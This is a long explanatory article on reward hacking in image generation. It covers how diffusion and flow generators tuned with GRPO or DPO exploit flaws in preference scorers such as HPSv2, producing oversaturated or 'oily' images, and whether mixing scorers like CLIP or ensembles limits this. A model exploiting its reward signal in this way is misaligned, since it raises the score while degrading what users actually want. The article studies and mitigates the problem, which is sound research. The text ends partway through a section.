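# Combining reward models to limit reward hacking in image generation

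## How image generators are tuned on scores, and how they exploit them

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what images look like but not which ones people prefer. Many developers therefore add a second stage, in which a reward model, or scorer, scores each generated image on its appeal, its match to the prompt or some other quality, and the developers adjust the generator to raise the scores. Scorers make mistakes, and this training tends to push the generator towards images that the scorer overrates. The scores then rise while the pictures get worse, a problem called reward hacking. A common remedy is to train the generator on a reward mixture, which combines several scorers in the hope that they do not all make the same mistake.

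### From noise to image

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models or flow models, and both kinds learn to remove noise. During training, the developer blends a real image with random noise and trains the network to separate the two. In the flow version the blend is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

where x_0 is the image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (all noise). The network learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Diffusion models weight the two ingredients differently, but Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, write both kinds with one general formula, and for the purposes of tuning they behave much alike.

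To make a picture, the program starts from random noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0, usually in a few dozen steps. At each step, the network uses the current noisy image and the prompt to predict the direction of the noise, and the program moves the image a little way in the opposite direction. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

In the early steps, while the image is still mostly noise, only large features can form, such as the subject's position and size. Texture, edges, fingers and lettering form late, when the layout hardly changes. A scorer therefore has little to judge until near the end. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored a diffusion model's predictions of the final image at points throughout a 40-step run. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, but only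 after step 30 could the scorer reliably tell good images from bad.

### What the scorers learned, and what they miss

The oldest scorer in regular use is the CLIP score. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers (an embedding), and training pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the cosine similarity between the two embeddings to judge captions written for photographs. Work on image generation uses the same score to judge the image against the prompt. The score is fairly good at checking content. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies that had one noun replaced by a wrong one, the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. But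 CLIP was not trained to judge whether a picture is well made, and Xu and colleagues found that its score agreed with expert annotators on which of two images was better in only 54.8% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

An aesthetic score has the opposite gap because it rates the picture without using the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong thing isn't penalized. The usual aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image features as input and is trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures.

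Human-preference scorers are meant to cover both. Their makers show people two or more images for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred image the higher score. If two images score s_1 and s_2, the usual model puts the probability that a person picks the first at exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)). The main scorers of this kind differ in whose preferences they were trained on.

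Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors for *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices and fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on them to make HPSv2. The annotators had to weigh prompt match against visual appeal, which Wu and colleagues note can conflict. A single score doesn't show which of the two decided a choice. Much of the later training work uses a newer release, HPSv2.1. PickScore starts from a CLIP model of the same size but uses data from volunteers. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people generated images from their own prompts and picked the ones they liked, then trained PickScore on 583,747 such examples. They observed that PickScore often favours a prettier image than plain CLIP does, sometimes one that is less faithful to the prompt. ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues, learned from about 137,000 comparisons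 by trained annotators and uses a different base network, BLIP, which mixes text and image features before it produces a score.

The next table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly. The first two columns come from Wu and colleagues, and the third comes from Kirstain and colleagues, who give half a point for some ties. Random guessing therefore scores 56.8 in the third column.

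| Scorer | ImageReward test set | HPSv2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 57.1 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | – |
| One person predicting another | 65.3 | 78.1 | 68.0 |

The good scorers match or beat a single human judge, but their accuracy depends on the images in the test. The aesthetic predictor scores 76.8 in one column and exactly chance in another, probably because the HPSv2 test set compares nine generators of very unequal quality, which makes many of its pairs easy. None of these test sets contains images from a generator tuned to raise the scorer's ratings, which are the images that matter here.

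Two other kinds of scorer are rule-based rewards and multimodal language models. A rule-based reward applies a fixed check, such as using an object detector like Grounding DINO to check for the things the prompt names, or a text reader to check for the requested words. A multimodal language model is a chatbot-like system that accepts images. Some of these models, such as UnifiedReward, write out a rating. With others, the developer uses the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, such as "yes" when asked whether the image fits the prompt.

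Both families can miss visible faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible structural faults and one that had none. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and UnifiedReward did so in 92. Ties are reasonable for a detector, since a chair with a melted leg is still detectable as a chair. The HPS preference score rarely tied, but it favoured the clean image in only 108 pairs, which is little better than chance.

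### Two ways of tuning

If the scorer is a neural network, the developer can use gradient-based tuning, which calculates how the score would change with each pixel and, from that, with each of the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues' version, Reward Feedback Learning, runs the 40-step sampler without tracking gradients until a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40. It then predicts the finished image directly, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. They chose late steps because they had found that scores become informative late in sampling. To keep the model from overfitting to the scorer, they mix in the original training loss on real images.

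Gradient-based tuning is direct, but it needs a differentiable scorer, and a check such as whether a detector found three dogs has no useful gradient. Reinforcement learning can use such a check because it needs only the score. It treats denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner image, and it receives a reward only at the end. In ordinary flow sampling, the starting noise determines every later step, so the training method adds a little noise at each step to make more than one result possible.

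Most of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model generates a group of G images, the scorer gives them rewards r_1 to r_G, and each image gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose four images score 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. The mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the third and fourth images more probable and those that produced the first two less probable, with a cap on the size of each update. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt on the same scale, but it also magnifies very small score gaps.

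Developers often add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the generator as it stood before tuning, and the training objective becomes

average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point and limits how much it improves, while a small β lets it move much further in pursuit of a higher score. The penalty depends only on the distance moved, so it slows useful and harmful changes equally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the related point that reducing the optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

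Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based tuning is more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning because it has direct access to the scorer's gradients. That may be true, but reinforcement learning doesn't prevent hacking either, as the next example shows.

### What counts as reward hacking

The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues distinguishes r*, people's actual judgment of an image, from r̃, the proxy score that stands in for it. Early in training the two usually rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the generator towards kinds of images that were rare or absent in the scorer's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. Reward hacking is the phase in which r̃ keeps rising while r* falls. According to the survey, the results include over-saturated colours, fine grid patterns, duplicated objects and, in bad cases, blank images.

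In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to tune FLUX.1-dev, an openly available flow model, with HPSv2 as the only reward. The run used 5,000 training prompts and groups of eight images, each group starting from the same noise. The HPSv2 score kept rising throughout, even as the images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the score again rose steadily, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The base model and prompts were the same in both runs, so the images most likely differed because each scorer has its own bias, which training amplified.

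The HPSv2-tuned model also got worse at following prompts. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position, its overall score fell from 62.9 to 59.3 and its counting score fell from 71.6 to 62.8. On UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, in which a multimodal language model answers specific questions about each image, its overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its score for following the requested style fell by almost nine points.

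A drop on a second measure can reflect a trade-off between things people want from an image, rather than reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues also give an example of this. They had trained another model on pairwise comparisons between images instead of raw scores. When they added a CLIP reward to that training, GenEval rose from 70.5 to 71.3, while the aesthetic score fell from 6.52 to 6.44 and PickScore from 23.02 to 22.86. The pictures showed no obvious artefacts. A user who cares about exact content might well choose the model trained with CLIP, while one who cares about looks might choose the model trained without it. The over-saturated images, by contrast, improved only the score, with colours no user had asked for. Trade-offs and hacking can be hard to tell apart in practice, since people may like a mild boost in saturation but dislike a strong one.

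### How developers detect it

The training score rises whether or not the model is hacking it, so detecting hacking requires other evidence. The easiest check is to rate the images with a held-out scorer, which was not used in training. If the training score climbs while the held-out score stalls or falls, the gain probably did not carry over to overall image quality.

The reverse inference is much weaker, as the HPSv2 run illustrates. Wang and colleagues measured the tuned model with three scorers not used in its training, and all three scores rose: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. They do not state which training step they measured, so these figures may predate the visible collapse. But the same comparison includes the benchmark losses above, so the held-out scores alone would have made the run look successful.

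Part of the explanation is that the scorers are related. Eyring and colleagues point out that HPSv2 and PickScore share a backbone, CLIP ViT-H/14, which each team fine-tuned on its own data. If that network represents strong colour in a way that fine-tuning on human choices easily turns into a preference for it, both scorers are likely to have that preference, and their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two. The aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP features. ImageReward has a different backbone and its score rose anyway, which suggests that shared architecture is only part of the cause. ImageReward's training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts, as did most of HPSv2's, and scorers that learned from similar prompts and similar tastes may reward the same excess. A held-out check is more informative when the scorer differs in backbone, in data and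 preferably in what it measures. In this run, the problem showed up on GenEval and UniGenBench, which measure content rather than appeal.

The scores are substitutes for human comparison, in which raters see an image from the tuned model beside one from the original, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. Human comparison is slow and costly, and individual judgments are noisy. Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from a strong generator and a weak one, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from two similar versions of Stable Diffusion. A tuned model and the original are often also similar, at least early in tuning, so a study needs many comparisons to detect a small difference reliably.

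Developers who look at samples from successive stages of training catch faults that nobody thought to measure. The over-saturation and the drift toward darker images are both visible at a glance. However, the few images shown in a paper may not be typical.

### Why mix scorers

If HPSv2 pushes towards garish colour and some other scorer marks garish colour down, then optimising both should remove the incentive. Eyring and colleagues give this reason for combining scorers: because the scorers learned from different prompts and preferences, each can make up for weaknesses in the others. The simplest mixture is a weighted sum,

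total reward = λ_1 · r_1 + λ_2 · r_2 + …

in which the developer chooses the weights λ. An exploit that raises the first score by a and lowers the second by b pays only if λ_1 · a is greater than λ_2 · b. So the protection depends on the second scorer actually reacting to the exploit, and on a weight large enough for its reaction to count. A shared blind spot, a defect that no scorer in the mixture penalises, makes b zero, and the exploit then pays at any weights.

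## A preference score combined with CLIP similarity: DanceGRPO

A human-preference scorer and the CLIP score are a natural first pair to combine. The preference scorer mostly rates how much people would like a picture, while CLIP measures how well the content matches the prompt but is poor at predicting which picture people would choose. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) tested the pair by tuning two generators with HPSv2.1 alone and then with HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. Three other teams have since run versions of the same comparison.

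### What adding CLIP changed

DanceGRPO is a form of GRPO for diffusion and flow models. For each prompt, the model generates 12 images from the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, so the cap on each update was the only part of the training objective that held the model near its original behaviour. They tuned FLUX.1-dev and the much older and weaker Stable Diffusion 1.4, using more than 10,000 training prompts.

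Training on HPSv2.1 alone tended to give unnatural images, which Xue and colleagues call "oily". Their example is a plain photo of a cup. Samples taken every 60 iterations up to iteration 300 of the FLUX run also show increasingly bright tones and more detail. Images looked more realistic when CLIP was added to the reward. The FLUX scores follow, with GenEval on a scale from 0 to 1 and PickScore as the held-out scorer.

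| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone produced the highest preference score but made the model clearly worse at following prompts. Adding CLIP to the reward reduced the HPS gain by a little under half, but both CLIP and GenEval ended above their starting values. The CLIP result is weak evidence because the second run trained on CLIP. GenEval is better evidence because it uses an object detector and neither run optimised it. Relying on PickScore would have been misleading, because it was highest for the model with the oily images.

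None of the four columns measures oiliness, so the evidence for that part of the claim is a set of sample images. The mixture reached an HPS score of only 0.343, so its images may also look more natural partly because training moved the model less far in the direction that HPS rewards. A fair test would compare it with an HPS-only model stopped at 0.343, which Xue and colleagues do not report. Weaker optimization for HPS can't explain the whole result, though, because it might have limited the losses in CLIP and GenEval but would not have raised both above the untuned model.

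The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 look quite different.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

Here HPSv2.1 alone raised CLIP and GenEval, and adding CLIP left GenEval almost unchanged. A likely reason is that HPS partly measures how well an image matches its prompt, since its annotators had to weigh this against visual appeal. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often gets the content wrong, so it can easily gain HPS points by drawing the right things. FLUX already gets most content right, so further gains would come mainly from style. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two set-ups differed in other ways. They sampled Stable Diffusion in 50 steps and FLUX in 25,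 and they recommend training only Stable Diffusion with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. Still, the benefit of adding CLIP evidently depends on the generator or on how the developer trains it.

When Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on CLIP alone, the CLIP score reached 0.421, compared with 0.395 with the mixture. The preference score and the CLIP score therefore each rose less with the mixture than they would have if trained on alone.

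Another problem after tuning was that different random seeds tended to produce similar images for the same prompt. Adding CLIP could not be expected to fix this, because HPSv2.1 and CLIP each score one image at a time and neither penalizes similarity between images.

### Summing advantages instead of scores

Xue and colleagues did not add the two scores together. They computed a separate advantage for each scorer and added those:

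A_i = (h_i − mean(h)) / std(h) + (c_i − mean(c)) / std(c)

where h_i and c_i are the HPS and CLIP scores of image i, and the means and standard deviations run over the images for that prompt. Their reason is that different scorers use different scales.

When scores are simply added, each scorer's influence depends on how widely its scores vary within the group, which can depend on the units used. Xue and colleagues report a PickScore of 0.224 for FLUX, while *Pref-GRPO* reports 22.42 for the same model, apparently the same quantity multiplied by a hundred. A developer who added PickScore to CLIP would give PickScore a hundred times more weight under the second convention than under the first. Dividing each scorer's scores by their standard deviation removes this difference.

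A small example shows how the summed advantages work. Suppose the model generates four images for one prompt:

| Image | HPS | CLIP | HPS advantage | CLIP advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.07 | +0.65 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | −0.53 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 | +1.60 | −1.62 | −0.02 |

If HPS were the only reward, training would strongly reinforce the fourth image, which might be a glossy picture that omits part of the prompt. With both scorers, that image's two advantages nearly cancel, so training barely changes how likely the model is to produce it. Training instead reinforces the second image most, because it has the best CLIP score and only a slightly low HPS score.

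Adding the raw scores gives totals of 0.70, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, which normalise to advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The second image again has the highest advantage, but training now strongly discourages images like the fourth. This happens because the CLIP scores in this group have a standard deviation of 0.031 and the HPS scores only 0.019, so CLIP has about 1.6 times the influence, although nobody chose that weight.

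The two methods also differ in how strongly they update the model when the scorers disagree. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores within the group, the summed advantages have a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ). This is 2 when the scorers fully agree and 0.30 in the example, where ρ is about −0.95, so a prompt on which the scorers conflict has little effect on the model. Summing the raw scores loses this information, because normalising the totals brings their standard deviation back to 1 however much the scorers disagree. This may be part of why Xue and colleagues found that summing advantages made training more stable, but they publish no run with summed scores for comparison.

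### When a score is nearly flat

A weakness of dividing by the standard deviation is that HPS keeps the same influence even when it rates the images as nearly equal. Suppose the HPS scores in the example were 0.318, 0.319, 0.320 and 0.323. The gaps and the standard deviation are both a tenth of what they were, so the HPS advantages are still −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Random errors of about 0.002 in the HPS scores would rarely have changed the order of the original four images, but they could easily decide the order of these. If the raw scores had been summed instead, these small HPS differences would hardly have mattered, and CLIP would have decided almost everything.

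In August 2025, Wang and colleagues named this problem the illusory advantage and argued that it is a root cause of reward hacking in GRPO. Images generated for the same prompt often look alike, especially when they start from the same noise, and scorers such as HPSv2 then give them nearly identical scores. Wang and colleagues write the advantage as Δr_i / σ_r, the difference between an image's score and the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. They factor 1/σ_r out of the update formula and conclude that updates become disproportionately large when σ_r is small.

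However, Δr_i shrinks along with σ_r, as in the example, so the advantages in a nearly flat group are no larger than those in any other group. The difference is that more of their value comes from noise or a small bias in the scorer, which the model learns from as if it were a real difference in quality. Limiting the size of these advantages would not help much, because they are already of ordinary size.

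Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A multimodal language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. With a group of G images, the reward for image i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

Training then turns the win rates into advantages as usual. In the four-image example, a judge that ranked the images in the same order as HPS would give win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. An unusually high score no longer gives the top image a larger advantage.

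Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with several rewards and compared the results. The fifth row of the table is a control in which they converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
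| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO has the best figure in every column, and its samples show neither the over-saturation of the HPSv2 run nor the dark style of the UnifiedReward run. Its largest gains on UniGenBench over the run on UnifiedReward scores were in text rendering (47.1 against 34.4) and logical reasoning (44.1 against 32.1).

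It is less clear why the method works. Wang and colleagues say that win rates spread the images more widely than scores do, which makes the advantages more reliable. But they also divide the win rates by their standard deviation, so a wider spread makes no difference by itself. Win rates also don't show when the scores in a group are nearly equal. The HPS scores in the example give the same win rates before and after the gaps between them shrink.

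The control run partly separates the effects of the two changes. Using win rates with the old scorer added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured improvement came from the better judge. However, Wang and colleagues report that win rates from the old scorer already reduced the visible darkening substantially, and they take this as evidence that the change of objective is the main stabilising factor. That may be right for the darkening, but the evidence is limited to samples from a single scorer.

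They also tested the method with an unreliable judge by reversing 10% of the comparisons at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. If the judge always preferred darker images, they would have higher win rates, and training would still push the model towards them.

The extra comparisons add an acceptable amount of time. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, and the time spent computing rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

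The third row of the table bears directly on DanceGRPO's claim. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2 plus CLIP and, as in DanceGRPO, the mixture brought GenEval back above its starting value, but they found that it only partly reduced the hacking in the images. A content benchmark score can evidently recover while people still see damage in the images. Wang and colleagues describe summing the scores, whereas DanceGRPO sums the advantages, so some of the difference may come from how the two rewards were combined.

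### The same comparison in MixGRPO and AdaGRPO

In *MixGRPO*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated the DanceGRPO comparison on FLUX.1-dev with more held-out scorers. MixGRPO is a faster training method that adds randomness in only a few denoising steps at a time and trains only those steps, moving from early steps to later ones as training proceeds. Li and colleagues ran both methods with HPSv2.1 alone and with HPSv2.1 plus CLIP. When combining the two scorers, they gave them equal weight and summed the advantages as Xue and colleagues had done. None of these runs trained on the scorers in the last three columns.

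| Method and reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.227 | 1.141 | 3.270 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.228 | 1.314 | 3.377 |
| MixGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.228 | 1.396 | 3.370 |
| MixGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.349 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 1.416 | 3.430 |

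The results follow the same pattern as the original FLUX experiment. Under both methods, training on HPSv2.1 alone lowers the CLIP score. Adding CLIP to the reward raises it above its starting value, though HPS ends lower than with HPSv2.1 alone. Held-out scores are also better with the mixture. For DanceGRPO, adding CLIP raises ImageReward from 1.141 to 1.314 and returns UnifiedReward, which drops clearly with HPSv2.1 alone, to roughly its starting value.

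The held-out scorers give conflicting results for the HPS-only DanceGRPO run. It scores slightly higher than the untuned model on ImageReward, the same on PickScore and lower on UnifiedReward, so a developer who checked only one scorer would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they used.

How much CLIP helps also depends on the training method. Adding it raised the ImageReward score by 0.173 under DanceGRPO but only 0.020 under MixGRPO, which already scored higher with HPS alone than DanceGRPO did with the mixture. Li and colleagues interpret the gains on held-out scorers as a sign that MixGRPO improves alignment in general and doesn't rely on reward hacking. However, the CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.372 in their own HPS-only run, which counts against so broad an interpretation, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that reward hacking occurs late in training. The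 figures may also understate the damage, because Li and colleagues used the original model for the last denoising steps with both MixGRPO and its baselines.

*AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, June 2026) reports further runs with a newer preference scorer, HPS-v3. HPSv2.1 is built on CLIP, but HPS-v3 is built on a multimodal language model, so it should share fewer of CLIP's errors. The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v3 alone and on HPS-v3 plus CLIP, using DanceGRPO, the closely related Flow-GRPO, and Flow-CPS, which adds noise during sampling in a way that leaves fewer grainy artefacts. The last two columns of the table give separate ratings for prompt alignment and coherence from a second version of UnifiedReward.

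| Method and reward | HPS-v3 | CLIP | ImageReward | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 13.28 | 0.390 | 1.05 | 3.255 | 3.655 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v3 | 14.71 | 0.379 | 1.15 | 3.230 | 3.673 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v3 and CLIP | 14.25 | 0.394 | 1.20 | 3.261 | 3.623 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v3 | 14.67 | 0.381 | 1.14 | 3.235 | 3.645 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v3 and CLIP | 13.86 | 0.391 | 1.14 | 3.248 | 3.629 |
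| Flow-CPS, HPS-v3 | 14.76 | 0.378 | 1.16 | 3.231 | 3.655 |
| Flow-CPS, HPS-v3 and CLIP | 14.32 | 0.393 | 1.22 | 3.261 | 3.618 |

The problem persisted with the newer scorer. Training on HPS-v3 alone lowered CLIP and alignment scores under all three methods, and adding CLIP to the reward recovered most or all of the loss. But adding CLIP also lowered coherence each time, to below the untuned model's rating. The differences in coherence are small, about 0.03 on a base of 3.65, and come from a single automated rater, though their direction is the same across the three methods. If coherence means roughly what its name suggests, adding CLIP preserved the pictures' content but made their parts fit together somewhat less well. This doesn't fit well with the idea that CLIP makes images more natural in general.

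The mixture-trained models also got worse at rendering text. When Bu and colleagues tested them on UniGenBench, the overall score rose from 59.9 to between 61.2 and 62.7, but the text score fell from 33.6 to 30.8 with Flow-GRPO, 30.5 with DanceGRPO and 27.3 with Flow-CPS. Neither scorer specifically measures whether the letters are right, so a model can lose this ability without losing much reward. However, the text score rose by about one point in Wang and colleagues' run with HPSv2 and CLIP.

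AdaGRPO is an addition to these three methods that makes training more effective. Before each training step, it tries ten candidate prompts and picks the one whose reward is closest to the model's recent average, so that the prompt is neither too easy nor too hard. It also adds a term to each image's advantage, so that the image is compared with that running average as well as with the rest of its group.

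With HPS-v3 as the only reward, adding AdaGRPO raised the HPS-v3 score but lowered both CLIP and alignment under all three methods. With Flow-GRPO, for example, HPS-v3 rose from 14.71 to 15.10 while CLIP fell from 0.379 to 0.370. With the mixture of HPS-v3 and CLIP as the reward, AdaGRPO raised both scores in every case. Better optimisation thus worsened the side effects of the single reward, and using the mixture avoided much of that harm. This is probably the clearest support in these papers for combining the two scorers, at least for prompt match.

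All of these later runs used FLUX.1-dev. The only evidence for a weaker generator is still DanceGRPO's experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the mixture barely raised the GenEval score.

### Human ratings

Three of the four papers report human evaluations, but none of these compares a model tuned on a preference score alone with one tuned on the mixture. Xue and colleagues asked human artists to judge FLUX images for 240 prompts, and the artists consistently preferred the tuned model to the original. This supports the tuning as a whole but doesn't show how much CLIP contributed. Li and colleagues ran a blind preference test on a different, much larger generator, HunyuanImage-3.0. Wang and colleagues checked the language model that grades UniGenBench by having five annotators answer yes-or-no questions about 400 test items. The model agreed with the annotators' majority 83% of the time.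 Bu and colleagues based their comparison on automated scores and sample images.

The claim that CLIP keeps images from looking oily therefore depends on pictures the researchers chose to publish. CLIP's effect on prompt-following has much better support, from GenEval and several held-out scorers.

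## Two preference scores with opposite colour biases: image inpainting

CLIP helps a preference scorer mainly by checking content that the scorer partly neglects. Combining scorers can also help when they judge the same feature but err in opposite directions. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found such a case in image inpainting, where a user masks part of a picture and a model fills the gap to suit the surroundings and a prompt. They tuned BrushNet, a diffusion model that tends to produce vivid images, and FLUX.1 Fill, a flow model that tends to produce plainer ones.

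### From scores to preference pairs

Yuan and colleagues used the scorers once, to label a fixed set of images, and then trained on those labels rather than scoring new images during training. For each masked picture and prompt, the untuned model made 16 candidates from different random seeds. A scorer rated all 16, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the preferred and rejected images in a preference pair.

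The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only these pairs. It adds noise to both images and measures how well the model removes it. If L_w and L_l are the tuned model's errors on the preferred and rejected images, and L_w^ref and L_l^ref are the original model's errors, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(−β · [(L_w − L_w^ref) − (L_l − L_l^ref)])

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the tuned model's error, compared with the original model's, drops more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. A larger β holds the model closer to the original.

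The team compared labels from nine scorers: the CLIP score, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, UnifiedReward, VQAScore and Perception Encoder. VQAScore uses a vision-language model for a yes-or-no check of prompt match, and Perception Encoder is a newer relative of CLIP.

They also built an ensemble from all nine scorers, each of which ranks the 16 candidates. The candidate with the best average rank becomes the preferred image, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected image. With three scorers, for example, a candidate ranked 1st, 2nd and 9th averages 4 and loses to one that all three rank 3rd. As with summed advantages, a scorer doesn't gain influence by having more variable scores. Averaging ranks also gives the same order as averaging each candidate's win rates across the scorers. Wang and colleagues used win rates as a reward in Pref-GRPO.

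### How far apart the two scorers are

Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4, a multimodal language model, to rate the tuned models' images for brightness, composition and colour on BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark. They interpreted higher ratings as brighter light, more complex composition and more vivid colour.

| Model | Labels from | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
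| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The ensemble always falls between the two scorers, and a second judge, Qwen3-VL, ranked the models in the same order in all six comparisons. But the gaps are large only for BrushNet, where the colour ratings differ by almost 11 points, compared with just over one point for FLUX.1 Fill.

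The table doesn't include the untuned models, so it can't show whether PickScore labels made the images duller than before or only less vivid than HPSv2 labels did. In the benchmark results for BrushNet, however, training on PickScore labels lowered the HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, so the two scores do conflict on that model. None of the other eight scorers' labels lowered it. The ensemble's BrushNet ratings lie between 74% and 82% of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's, possibly because PickScore differed from the other scorers and supplied only one of the nine rankings.

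The conflict largely disappears on FLUX.1 Fill. HPSv2 labels raised the PickScore rating from 22.327 to 22.356, slightly more than PickScore's own labels did (22.341).

Yuan and colleagues trace the biases to the scorers' training data. They sampled 1,000 preference pairs from each scorer's dataset and had GPT-4 rate the images. In HPSv2's data, the images people preferred scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. This explains well why HPSv2 favours vivid images, but on the same reasoning PickScore should be neutral rather than have the opposite bias.

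Whether a bias does harm depends on how the model's images look before training. BrushNet trained on HPSv2 labels produced glaring light, overly intricate detail and unnatural colours, but the same labels gave pleasing results with FLUX.1 Fill, whose original images were plain.

### Ensemble labels against single-scorer labels

In the first round of experiments, every run used the same training settings, and only the source of the labels changed. GPT-4 gave each result up to 40 points for looks, 30 for structure and 30 for prompt match. These are the totals on BrushBench and on a second benchmark, EditBench.

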